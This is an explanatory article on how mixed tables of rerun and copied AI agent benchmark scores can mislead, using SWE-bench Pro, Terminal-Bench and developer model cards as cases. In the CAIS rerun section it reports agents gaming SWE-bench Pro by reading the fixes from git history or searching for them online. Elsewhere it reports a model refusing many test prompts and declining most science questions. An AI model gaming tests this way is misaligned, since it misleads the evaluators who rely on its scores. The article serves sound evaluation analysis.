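# Comparing AI agents when some baseline scores are rerun and others are copied

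## How agents are scored and compared

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser to work through a task in many steps. Developers and researchers compare agents by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks and grading methods, and listing the scores in a table. Running every agent takes time and money, so authors often run only some of them and copy the other scores from a public ranking, a developer's announcement or an earlier paper. Because different people then produced the scores in different ways, a difference between two scores may come from the testing rather than the agents.

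A language model on its own only takes in and produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools and control code that pass it instructions, carry out the commands it writes and return the results. The model and scaffold together form an agent system, so the same model in two scaffolds makes two systems, and their scores can differ. Many sources call the scaffold a "harness", but some use that word for the software that runs a whole benchmark.

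### One task, from instruction to grade

SWE-bench Pro is a benchmark of software engineering tasks from Scale AI, an American data and evaluation company. Deng, Da and colleagues built it from the histories of 41 software projects (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). They looked for pairs of consecutive commits (saved versions of the code) in which the later commit fixed a bug or added a feature. The agent starts from the earlier version and is graded with the tests that the project's developers added in the later one. The rest of the change serves as a reference solution. These solutions average 107.4 lines of code across 4.1 files. Outsiders can run only the 731 public tasks out of the total 1,865.

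One task comes from Open Library, an Internet Archive project that aims to create a web page for every published book. Its import tool looked up missing book details on Amazon and ISBNdb, and the agent has to add Google Books as a fallback. The agent receives a problem statement, a list of requirements and a description of the interface. One requirement is to log a warning and skip the book if Google Books returns more than one match. The interface description lists the exact names of the functions the tests call, such as `fetch_google_book`, because a working solution that used different names would fail.

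The agent runs in a container, an isolated environment with the project and the software it depends on already installed. The scaffold sends the model the task and a list of tools. In SWE-Agent, the scaffold that Deng and colleagues used, these include a command line, a file viewer, search functions, an editor and a command for submitting the work. The model responds with a tool call, such as a search for the code that queries Amazon. The scaffold executes the call and adds the output to the conversation, and the model then makes its next call. On the Open Library task, an agent would typically read several files, write the new functions, test them and fix what fails. The loop ends when the model submits its work or reaches the turn limit, which Deng and colleagues set at 50.

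Agents are graded only on the code they produce. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the new feature works. Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the original code and show whether the agent has broken something else. In Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's public ranking, a task counts as resolved only if the code passes both groups of tests, so an agent gets no credit for a partly working feature.

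Terminal-Bench applies the same scheme to general command-line work, such as compiling code, training models or configuring systems. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 consists of an instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution. The benchmark comes with Terminus-2, a plain scaffold that works with any model. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes Terminus-2 as a loop in which the model sends keystrokes to a terminal session that stays open throughout the task. For version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench team moved grading into a second container, which rules out many ways to cheat the tests.

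An agent's score is its success rate, the percentage of tasks it solved. Each task on the public part of SWE-bench Pro is worth about 0.14 percentage points. With one attempt per task, the rate estimates pass@1, the chance of solving a task on a single attempt. A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so some testers average several runs of the whole set. Anthropic reported 82 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in its April 2026 system card for the model Claude Mythos Preview, based on five attempts at each of the 89 tasks, or 445 trials.

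Every such score has a margin of error, which Scale Labs puts at about 3.6 percentage points in either direction for scores near 50 percent. The standard formula for a random sample of 731 tasks gives the same figure: 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 731) ≈ 0.036.

### Configurations, baselines and copied scores

A success rate applies to a specific configuration: the model version, the scaffold, the sampling settings (which control the randomness in the model's output), the limits, the task set, the grader and anything else that defines the run. Even the text of the task matters. When Deng and colleagues kept the same models and tests but gave agents the problem statements without the requirements and the interface, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9 to 8.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7 to 8.2 percent. Deng and colleagues attribute the fall to tests that accept one particular form of solution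 and reject other valid ones.

A baseline is a system that authors compare a new system with. An own run is a score that a table's authors measured themselves, whether for their own system or for a baseline. A copied score is one they took from elsewhere without rerunning it. Many copied scores come from leaderboards, which are public rankings of results on one benchmark, or from model cards (some developers say "system cards"), which are documents in which a developer describes a model, its test results and its risks. A developer-reported score is one that the system's maker published. A mixed table contains both own runs and copied scores.

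Copied scores can lose part of the configuration that produced them. The Terminal-Bench 3.0 results list the scaffold next to the model, as in "GPT-5.6 Sol (Codex)" at 34.4 percent and "Fable 5 (Claude Code)" at 33.8 percent. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page republishes results from the version 2.0 leaderboard, and its ranking shows only the best combination of scaffold and model for each model version. If an author copies the score and the model's name from either source but omits the scaffold, a score for an agent system looks like a score for a model.

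The Mythos Preview card has a typical mixed table, with some scores from Anthropic's own runs and others copied. On SWE-bench Pro, it lists 77.8 percent for Mythos Preview, 53.4 for the older Claude Opus 4.6, 57.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 54.2 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to a note under the table, Anthropic took the competitors' figures from their developers' system cards or from leaderboards. The 57.7 also appears in OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-5.4*. OpenAI ran the test in what it calls a research environment, with reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before it answers or acts) at "xhigh", the highest setting. It did not name the scaffold. The 53.4 for Opus 4.6 comes from Anthropic's own run, so it would be a copied score in another developer's table.

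### The Center for AI Safety's rerun of SWE-bench Pro

In 2026 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit research organization, tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 itself for its public dashboard of AI progress. It ran every model in the same scaffold, Terminus-2, because it considered a uniform setup fairer than each developer's own. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 56.7 percent of the tasks and GPT-5.4 at xhigh effort solved 50.5 percent. In the developers' own figures, GPT-5.4 scores higher.

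With two scores for each model, an author can fill a table in four ways.

| Where the two scores come from | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | Leader | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIS reran both models | 56.7 | 50.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.2 |
| The developers reported both scores | 53.4 | 57.7 | GPT-5.4 | 4.3 |
| CAIS reran Opus 4.6; OpenAI reported GPT-5.4 | 56.7 | 57.7 | GPT-5.4 | 1.0 |
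| Anthropic reported Opus 4.6; CAIS reran GPT-5.4 | 53.4 | 50.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9 |

Every number in the table is a published score, yet each model leads in two of the four rows. The gap between the models changes by 10.5 points, or about 77 tasks, when both reruns are replaced with developer-reported scores. The change is this large because CAIS measured Opus 4.6 at 3.3 points above Anthropic's figure and GPT-5.4 at 7.2 points below OpenAI's. Someone who reran only Opus 4.6 and copied the other score would find GPT-5.4 ahead by one point, well within the margin of error. Someone who reran only GPT-5.4 would find Opus 4.6 ahead, and neither person's table would show any sign of a problem.

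CAIS ran the 731 public tasks through Harbor, a framework that starts the containers, runs the agents and collects the grades. Each task had 8 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory, and the agent and the grader could each run for up to 100 minutes. CAIS fixed faults it found in Harbor during its first large runs.

CAIS also changed the benchmark to stop agents from looking up the answers. Each public task comes from a real project whose later history contains the answer, and an agent with an unrestricted command line can find it. CAIS collected runs in which agents did so, either by using the version-control program git to read the fix from the project's stored history or by searching for the corrected code online. CAIS therefore moved the history to a hidden folder and gave the agent a fresh copy of the project with a single commit, restoring the original only for grading. It also blocked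 five GitHub addresses inside the container. CAIS cautions that stronger models may find other ways around the test, and that the official Harbor copies of the tasks may still have the original weakness.

*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, also describes altering the benchmark's containers so that agents could not read answers from git. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Two scores labeled "SWE-bench Pro" may therefore come from different versions of the benchmark, only one of which lets agents read the answers. This difference could account for part of GPT-5.4's lower score in the rerun, but it cannot account for Opus 4.6's higher score, since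 removing a chance to cheat does not help an agent.

To check its setup, CAIS made a second set of runs with the GPT-5.4 models in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, with the same fixes. An anchor run is an evaluator's own run of a baseline that already has a published score, made to see how much the scores from the two setups differ. CAIS included two smaller and cheaper versions of GPT-5.4, mini and nano, and also ran Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, in Terminus-2.

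| Model | CAIS, Terminus-2 | CAIS, Codex CLI | Developer-reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 50.5 | 54.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (xhigh) | 38.3 | 50.7 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano (xhigh) | 37.4 | 52.1 | 52.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4 | none published | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7 | none published | 53.4 |

All three GPT-5.4 models scored higher in Codex CLI than in Terminus-2, and the smaller two gained the most. Nano rose by 14.7 points, to within 0.3 of OpenAI's figure. The full GPT-5.4 gained 4.2 points, which reduced its shortfall from 7.2 points to 3.0, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance. For the older GPT-5, CAIS puts the difference between the two scaffolds at 25 points. The scaffold also changes how the three GPT-5.4 models compare with one another. In Terminus-2, the full model leads both smaller ones by at least 12 points. In Codex CLI, it leads mini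 by 4.0 points and nano by 2.6, and nano overtakes mini. Nano in Codex CLI also outscores the full GPT-5.4 in Terminus-2.

The results for the Claude models are harder to interpret. CAIS's score for Opus 4.5 is within 0.2 points of Anthropic's, but its score for Opus 4.6 is not, so a match on one model doesn't guarantee a match on the developer's next model. CAIS published no runs of the Claude models in Claude Code, Anthropic's counterpart to Codex CLI, so it is unclear whether Opus 4.6 would also gain from its developer's scaffold. CAIS also did not state the reasoning effort for the Claude models, the number of attempts per task or a margin of error.

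In the first table, only the two reruns compare the models under the same conditions, but the result depends on which scaffold the models share. CAIS found a 6.2-point lead for Opus 4.6 in one simple scaffold. In another, mini-swe-agent, Scale Labs lists GPT-5.4 at 59.1 percent and Opus 4.6 at 51.9, a 7.2-point lead for GPT-5.4. A shared scaffold makes the comparison cleaner, but the result is specific to that scaffold.

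Newer models have since superseded both. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* lists four later Opus models, from 4.7 to 5.5, and OpenAI's newer models include GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken and stopped recommending the benchmark. The best pass rate on it had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Some tables still mix rerun and copied scores. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic compares its own run of Opus 5.5 with a score for GPT-6 Astra "as reported by OpenAI".

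Gaps like those between CAIS's scores and the developers' can come from differences in the scaffold, sampling settings, reasoning effort, number of attempts, hardware, or limits on steps, time, tokens and money. They can also come from changes to the tasks, the grader or the model, from the choice of which result to publish, and from chance.

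## Where the numbers in a comparison table come from

Whoever runs a benchmark chooses the scaffold, settings and limits, and decides how much of this to publish. Readers therefore need to know who ran the test before they can judge a score. The scores in agent tables come from six common sources.

| Origin | Who chose the configuration | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Own run | The table's authors, both for their own system and for any baseline they rerun | The settings, code and logs that the authors publish |
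| Developer-reported | The system's developer | The settings that the developer discloses; a rerun is possible if the system is available |
| Submitted to a leaderboard | The person or company that submitted it, within the leaderboard's rules | The leaderboard entry and any logs that the operator requires |
| Run by the leaderboard's operator | The operator, often with the same settings for every model | The operator's published method and sometimes its logs |
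| Run by the benchmark's authors | The benchmark's authors | The benchmark's paper and code |
| Copied from another paper's table | Whoever ran the original test | Whether the two numbers match, and more only if the earlier paper gives its source |

Some scores fit two rows. For example, the GPT-5.4 figure in the Mythos Preview card is both developer-reported and copied, so a reader who wants more detail on its configuration has to check OpenAI's announcement.

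Some leaderboard operators publish their settings in detail. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes the firm's prompt templates and lists its temperature, a sampling setting, as 0 for ordinary models and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends another value. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, links most of its own runs to logs that contain every exchange with the model and the grading of each answer. Such logs can explain odd results. On one multiple-choice test, three models scored between 13 and 15 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, because they did not write their answers in the required form.

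Even when one operator runs every model, the models may use different scaffolds. For its Coding Agent Index, Artificial Analysis runs models in their makers' scaffolds. In its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex, the Claude models in Claude Code and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 in Muse Code. The index therefore compares whole agent systems.

When scores are submitted, the operator can only check what someone else ran. Epoch AI relies on the benchmarks' creators to verify the outside results it republishes, and acknowledges that it knows less about the methods behind these scores than about its own runs.

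Details are easily lost when a score passes through several tables. The trade publication R&D World (2026) combined figures from two Anthropic system cards and OpenAI's launch material for GPT-5.5. Its row for Terminal-Bench 2.1 lists Claude Fable 5 at 84.3 percent and GPT-5.5 at "83.4 with Codex CLI", so only the GPT-5.5 entry includes a scaffold. According to a note under the table, a task switches from Fable 5 to the older Claude Opus 4.8 if a safety classifier intervenes. Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, scored 88.0. Copying "Fable 5, 84.3" without the note would credit Fable 5 alone with a score that two models produced.

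### Google's evaluation note for Gemini 3.5 Flash

In May 2026 Google published results for its model Gemini 3.5 Flash together with a methods note, Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026). The note covers 13 benchmarks. The competing models include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

By default, Google took each competitor's scores from that competitor's developer. It used results at the highest reasoning effort, or the best available results if the developer had published none at that level. Two scores for the same competitor can therefore come from different effort settings. The note also gives exceptions for individual benchmarks. Seven of the 13 benchmarks test agents.

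| Benchmark | What the agent does | Source of Gemini's score | Source of competitors' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Works in a command line | Google's own run in Terminus-2 | Public leaderboard, Terminus-2 results only |
| SWE-bench Pro | Changes code in software projects | Google's own runs in an internal scaffold, average of five | Their developers |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operates a desktop computer | Google's own runs, average of five | Their developers |
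| Toolathlon | Completes tasks across many applications | The benchmark's authors | Their developers |
| MCP Atlas | Finds and calls outside tools | Scale AI's leaderboard | Scale AI's leaderboard |
| Finance Agent v2 | Does financial research | Vals AI's leaderboard | Vals AI's leaderboard |
| GDPval-AA | Produces professional work such as reports | Artificial Analysis's leaderboard | Artificial Analysis's leaderboard |

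For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Google compared only scores from models running in the Terminus-2 scaffold. This excluded scores from developers' own scaffolds, such as GPT-5.5's 83.4 percent in Codex CLI. For SWE-bench Pro, Gemini ran in an internal version of Antigravity, Google's own coding agent, while the competitors' scores came from whatever scaffolds their developers had used. Outsiders cannot repeat the Gemini run without that internal version.

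A lead for Gemini on Terminal-Bench 2.1 would therefore be better evidence about the model than an equal lead on SWE-bench Pro, where changing only the scaffold changed the scores in CAIS's reruns. The SWE-bench Pro row could still be a reasonable comparison of complete agent systems if every developer had used its best scaffold, but the note does not list the competitors' scaffolds. Even the Terminal-Bench row has a weakness, because Google ran one side and other people ran the other, possibly on different hardware.

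The entry for OSWorld-Verified is the most detailed. Google used the benchmark's public software, a 1080p screen, one attempt per run and at most 100 steps. It also names the code library that controlled the mouse and keyboard. An outsider could come close to repeating this test. The competitors' developers may have set different limits, which the note does not list.

On Toolathlon, Google's model has a more independent score than its competitors do. The benchmark's authors, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, supplied the results for the Gemini models, while the competitors' scores are by default the figures their own developers reported. In each of the last three rows of the table, a single outside organization published all the scores.

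The scores on the other six benchmarks, which mostly test single answers, come from equally varied sources. On CharXiv Reasoning, a test about charts, Google ran GPT-5.5 itself but not the Claude models. On MMMU-Pro, a test with images, it ran Claude Opus 4.7 but not GPT-5.5. On Humanity's Last Exam, it ran only its own models. The scores for ARC-AGI-2 and Blueprint-Bench 2 come from outside leaderboards. Google ran every model itself only on MRCR v2, which tests how well a model finds details in very long texts. Overall, all the models had the same tester on six of the 13 benchmarks, while Gemini and at least some competitors had different testers on the other seven.

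### OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, has a larger table but gives less information about where the scores come from. The table compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol, three Claude models and Gemini 3.8 Flash on dozens of tests. Footnotes explain some of the competitors' scores. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, with GPT-5.4 as the grader. On OSWorld 2.0, a newer desktop benchmark, the score for Claude Opus 5 comes from a reproduction by the benchmark's authors.

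That footnote also mentions that Anthropic used modified tasks and grading for OSWorld 2.0 in its system card for Fable 5.1. OpenAI chose scores from the official settings instead. But for BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, OpenAI listed Claude scores that include three modifications from the same card. An author who copies scores also chooses between versions of a benchmark, and readers can see that choice only if the author mentions it.

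Several footnotes describe special conditions for OpenAI's models. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent in OpenAI's scaffold, which changes two settings. Claude Opus 5 is listed at 30.2 percent in the same row, without a footnote. On ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, OpenAI removed the six-hour time limit for its two models, which it says had little effect because they work fast. The scores for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in that row come from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards.

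For other agent benchmarks, the table doesn't give the origin of the scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra has 57.9 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 has 55.8 percent. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, GPT-6 Astra has 74.1 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash has 73.8 percent. OpenAI might have run the competing models itself, or copied the scores from their developers or a leaderboard. Without knowing which, a reader can conclude little from a lead of 0.3 points. Anthropic's later table for Claude Opus 5.5 does label its copied score for GPT-6 Astra.

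Authors also choose which scores to copy. In the row for Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at 67.0, Claude Fable 5 at 67.2 and Claude Opus 5 at 68.1. The cell for Claude Fable 5.1 is blank, but Artificial Analysis ranked that model first, with a score of 70. That score may not have been out when OpenAI prepared the table, so the blank is not evidence of bad faith. Still, a reader of the row would think Claude Opus 5 led the index.

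### Why authors copy scores

The most obvious reason to copy scores is cost. An agent may call a model hundreds of times on one task, and a fair rerun covers every task for every baseline. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard project spent about $40,000 running nine models on nine benchmarks. Epoch AI says it takes some results from outside sources partly because some benchmarks would be "prohibitively expensive" for it to run.

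Lack of access can also prevent reruns. Some developers keep models for internal use, as Google did with its early language models PaLM and Gopher, and Epoch AI has not run such models itself. Public models can also be hard to test. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations were unable to evaluate Claude Fable 5 fully because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Claude Opus 4.8. The fallback rate was 100 percent on the ProgramBench benchmark. Testers could not easily tell which model they were measuring. Anthropic then withdrew its latest models, so outside testers could no longer rerun them.

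OpenAI ran into similar refusals. It left the Fable models out of three science benchmarks because they declined most of the questions. On HealthBench Professional, it let Claude Opus 5 answer whenever Fable 5.1 refused.

Reruns also fail for technical reasons. Google's policy for an earlier model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, was to run competitors only if neither their developers nor an official leaderboard had published a score. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 returned empty responses on the mathematics and chemistry olympiads, and that GPT-5.2 kept timing out on Codeforces, a set of programming contest problems. Google left those results out. Agent benchmarks need far more calls than these tests, and one failed call can spoil a long run.

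Some scores are copied because the code needed to rerun them is not available. No competitor can test its own model in Google's internal version of Antigravity, so anyone who wants to include Gemini's SWE-bench Pro result has to copy it. Other scores are copied for lack of time, since a company preparing a launch may have only days to test a competitor's newest model, and researchers face conference deadlines.

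Copying a score can be fairer than rerunning the baseline. Developers usually know best how to configure their own systems, and authors who rerun a competitor's system have little incentive to search for the settings that help it most. GPT-5.4 did worse in Terminus-2 than in OpenAI's own scaffold, so OpenAI could reasonably have objected if a competing developer had published only the Terminus-2 score. Copying avoids this problem, but the systems being compared then have different configurations.

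Researchers in other fields had trouble with comparisons between papers before AI agents existed. In *Benchmarking Crimes*, van der Kouwe, Andriesse and colleagues (2018) surveyed 50 computer security papers from 2010 and 2015. Of the 13 papers from 2015 that compared a new defense with competitors and could be judged on this point, four treated the competitors unfairly, for example by giving them poor settings. One more gave too little detail to tell. Seven of 34 papers from that year left out software versions, which are needed to repeat or reuse their results. The researchers also acknowledge that time pressure can make good practice impossible.

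A more recent review, *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), collected 1,511 published comparisons with SMOTE, a method from 2002 that adds artificial examples to unbalanced training data. New methods beat SMOTE in 79.0 percent of the comparisons that had a winner, but the papers proposing those methods reported these results, and independent studies found smaller gains when they used stronger models. Each paper used its own test procedure, so the review does not combine the scores into a ranking.

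### The Evaluation Cards audit

A copied score is easier to judge when a second party has tested the same system. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined how often this happens. They gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The data came from common evaluation software, leaderboards and community contributors, largely through a shared format called Every Eval Ever. Their software first matched different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4".

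The audit then grouped the results by model, benchmark and metric. For each combination, it recorded who had reported a score and which settings were missing, and it flagged a disagreement when different parties' scores differed by more than 5 percent.

For 98.2 percent of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark in the collection, only one party had reported a score, so a reader has no second score to compare it with. In 181 cases, different organizations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. Their scores differed by more than the threshold in 94 of these cases (51.9 percent).

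That share depends on which comparisons count. Of the roughly 900 pairs with scores from more than one party, only 7.2 percent crossed the threshold, probably because most of the parties had reported different metrics, which left nothing to compare. The 51.9 percent figure is more relevant to a mixed table, where the scores in a row are supposed to measure the same thing, but it comes from a small and unusual group of results.

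Reuel and colleagues looked for the temperature and maximum output length, and found that 96.5 percent of the combinations lacked at least one of the fields needed for a rerun. For agents, they also looked for the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, and every agent result lacked both. On 180 pairs that both developers and outside testers had reported, developers filled in none of the basic fields, and outside testers filled in 16.6 percent on average.

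Agent benchmarks also had the highest share of results reported only by the developer, at 15.1 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for general benchmarks and 0.8 percent for safety benchmarks.

The 5 percent threshold is a weak point of the audit because it is the same for every benchmark and does not account for chance. Suppose two testers each run the same agent once on every task, in identical configurations, and the agent has an even chance of solving each task. Their scores would differ by more than five percentage points about half the time on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and about 6 percent of the time on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. An even chance on every task is the worst case. Real agents' scores vary less because the agents solve some tasks nearly always and others almost never. Even so, some of the 94 disagreements could be noise, particularly on small benchmarks,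 and the threshold can miss real differences of less than 5 percent on large ones.

A tester may have published a setting even if the field for it is blank. Deng and colleagues published their turn limit for SWE-bench Pro, and Google published its step limit for OSWorld-Verified. Such details appear in papers and notes, and can be lost when someone transfers the score to a database. The figure of 100 percent therefore describes the records in the collection, and the original documents may be more complete. Someone who copies scores from a database still won't see the missing settings. The collection also overrepresents English-language benchmarks and leading models, so the percentages may not hold for AI evaluation in general.

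### Whether developers inflate their scores

Developers have an interest in high scores, so readers may suspect that the scores they report are inflated. Epoch AI tested this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, by comparing the published scores of eight models, one per developer, with the results of its own runs. GPQA Diamond tests single answers, but the comparison is useful here because in agent testing one outside party rarely checks many developers in the same way.

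| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

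For each model, Epoch AI divided the difference between the developer's score and its own by the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in Epoch AI's score. A result above 1.96 or below −1.96 would have counted as statistically significant. The largest was 1.0, for Llama 4 Maverick, and Mistral Large had −1.0. Epoch AI concluded that most developers' scores agree closely with its own and that systematic overestimation is rare.

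However, the test could have missed moderate inflation. OpenAI could have published a GPT-5 score as high as 88.8, more than four points above Epoch AI's result, and the difference would not have been statistically significant. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used one from another tester that Mistral had endorsed. Six of the seven scores that developers reported themselves are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points. The standard error of that average is about 1.0 if the errors are independent, so chance could explain the difference, and large inflation across all seven developers is unlikely.

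Individual scores can still be far apart. Anthropic reported 65 percent on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not among the eight models in the comparison. Epoch AI ran the model 16 times and got an average of 55 percent, with an uncertainty of 3 points. Epoch AI believes that different settings caused the gap but could not identify them, since testers often don't report the prompt and the temperature. Agent benchmarks have many more settings that could differ.

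There is less evidence for agents, but in CAIS's reruns of SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 nano (run in Codex CLI) scored nearly the same as their developers had reported. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than Anthropic had reported, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the reported score were inflated.

Agreement between two tables is weaker evidence that a score is right if one table may have copied from the other. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, OpenAI's table lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 31.4 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 26.9 percent. Anthropic's table has the same figures, according to the software company Vellum. OpenAI doesn't say where it got them, so the match may only show that OpenAI copied them correctly. Anthropic's table gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a higher score, 19.6 percent, than the 18.1 percent in OpenAI's own table.

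A developer can also gain an advantage without reporting anything false. Every score in OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra is the maximum at any level of reasoning effort. Taking the highest of several results tends to raise a score even when the levels perform equally well, because it selects for lucky runs. A competitor's score in the same row was not raised in this way if it came from a single setting.

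## What a fair comparison should hold fixed

Whether a comparison is fair depends on what it is meant to compare. The developers' own scores on SWE-bench Pro put GPT-5.4 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. These scores are weak evidence that GPT-5.4 is the better model, because part of the gap may come from the scaffolds. They are stronger evidence about the complete agents the two companies could build, because a company's scaffold is part of its agent.

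*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this point with two imaginary models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. The gap is evidence about the models if both ran in one shared setup, but about the complete agents if engineers optimized a separate agent around each model. A reader who sees only the two scores can't tell which comparison was made.

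### The candidate boundary and the condition policy

Zhu and colleagues ask evaluators to set a candidate boundary before comparing scores. This boundary separates what is being compared from the test setup. Prompts, tools and memory fall outside it if the candidate is a model, but inside it if the candidate is a complete agent system, in which case each system may have its own.

The condition policy covers everything outside the boundary. An evaluator can keep a factor the same for every candidate, match it as closely as the candidates allow, or vary it according to a plan announced in advance. Any other important difference outside the boundary is a confound, because it can cause a score gap that readers would wrongly credit to the candidates.

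Whether memory should be held fixed depends on what is being compared. A long run can produce more text than a model can take in at once. Some scaffolds then drop the oldest messages, while others summarize them or store them for later retrieval. A model may fail a task only because its scaffold dropped a fact it needed. Better memory is a legitimate advantage when comparing complete systems, but a comparison of models needs to give both the same memory policy. Otherwise, the scores measure each model combined with its memory policy.

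Identical conditions are sometimes impossible. OpenAI's strict mode for tool calls accepts a tool definition only if every field is marked as required, while Gemini accepts only part of a common format for such definitions. An evaluator may therefore have to write two definitions of the same tool. Zhu and colleagues accept this as long as the evaluator keeps the translation rules fixed and publishes them.

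An evaluator can deliberately vary the setup to test whether a result is robust, for example by running the same two models in several scaffolds and reporting whether their order stays the same. The order of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro would fail this test because it reversed between Terminus-2 and mini-swe-agent.

### Three questions a table can answer

Zhu and colleagues discuss two kinds of candidate, models and complete agent systems. The same reasoning applies to scaffolds, so a table of agent scores might answer three questions, one for each kind of candidate.

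| Question | What must be equal | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is better in one scaffold? | The scaffold, limits, tasks and grader | The model |
| Which scaffold is better with one model? | The model version, its settings, the limits, tasks and grader | The prompts, tools, memory and control code |
| Which complete agent system is better under common rules? | The tasks, the grader, and the rules on time, money, hardware and internet access | The model, the scaffold and any settings that the rules leave to the makers |

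CAIS compared GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in Terminus-2, which shows how the models differ in that scaffold but not in others. CAIS also ran GPT-5.4 in both Terminus-2 and Codex CLI, so its results can be used to compare the two scaffolds, though only with that model.

Zhu and colleagues compare evaluating complete systems to motor racing. A test bench can compare two engines under the same load, but a Formula 1 lap time also depends on the car, the driver, the tires and the strategy. A faster lap therefore doesn't prove that the engine is better, though lap time is still the right measurement for deciding who wins the race.

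In the ARC Prize 2026 contests on the competition site Kaggle, entrants supply a complete system, which must run without internet access on fixed hardware within a time limit. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and OpenAI's Codex software. To fit the model onto the permitted hardware, Frieder removed parts of it and stored other parts at lower precision. The agents also kept files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses, and some submissions used further training on recorded runs. The system scored 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard for the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, with one graphics processor and nine hours to run. Frieder credits the combination of many choices rather than any single component.

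The score is therefore a result for the whole entry, and copying it into a table of models as the result for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next would be a mistake.

### The argument for equal conditions

Researchers who want to compare models usually ask for equal conditions: the same scaffold and limits for everyone. The argument has three steps.

1. An agent's score depends on the model and on the rest of the configuration.
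2. If two runs have the same configuration except for the model, only the model and chance can explain a gap between their scores.
3. After enough runs to rule out chance, the evaluator can therefore credit the gap to the model.

The second step assumes that one scaffold creates the same conditions for every model, which may be false. Developers train models to work with particular tools and ways of storing a conversation, so a scaffold that follows one developer's conventions suits that developer's models better than others. Some models then lose points for reasons unrelated to the skill under test, even though they all run with the same code.

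This problem is especially serious when the shared scaffold is a model developer's product. If an evaluator ran Claude in Codex, the score might mostly reflect how well Claude fits software that OpenAI designed for its own models. Zhu and colleagues warn against assuming that such products are suitable for comparing models from different companies.

A plainer scaffold reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because it can lack a feature that one model needs more than another. GPT-5.4 nano scores much lower in Terminus-2 than in Codex CLI, which suggests that the loss can be large.

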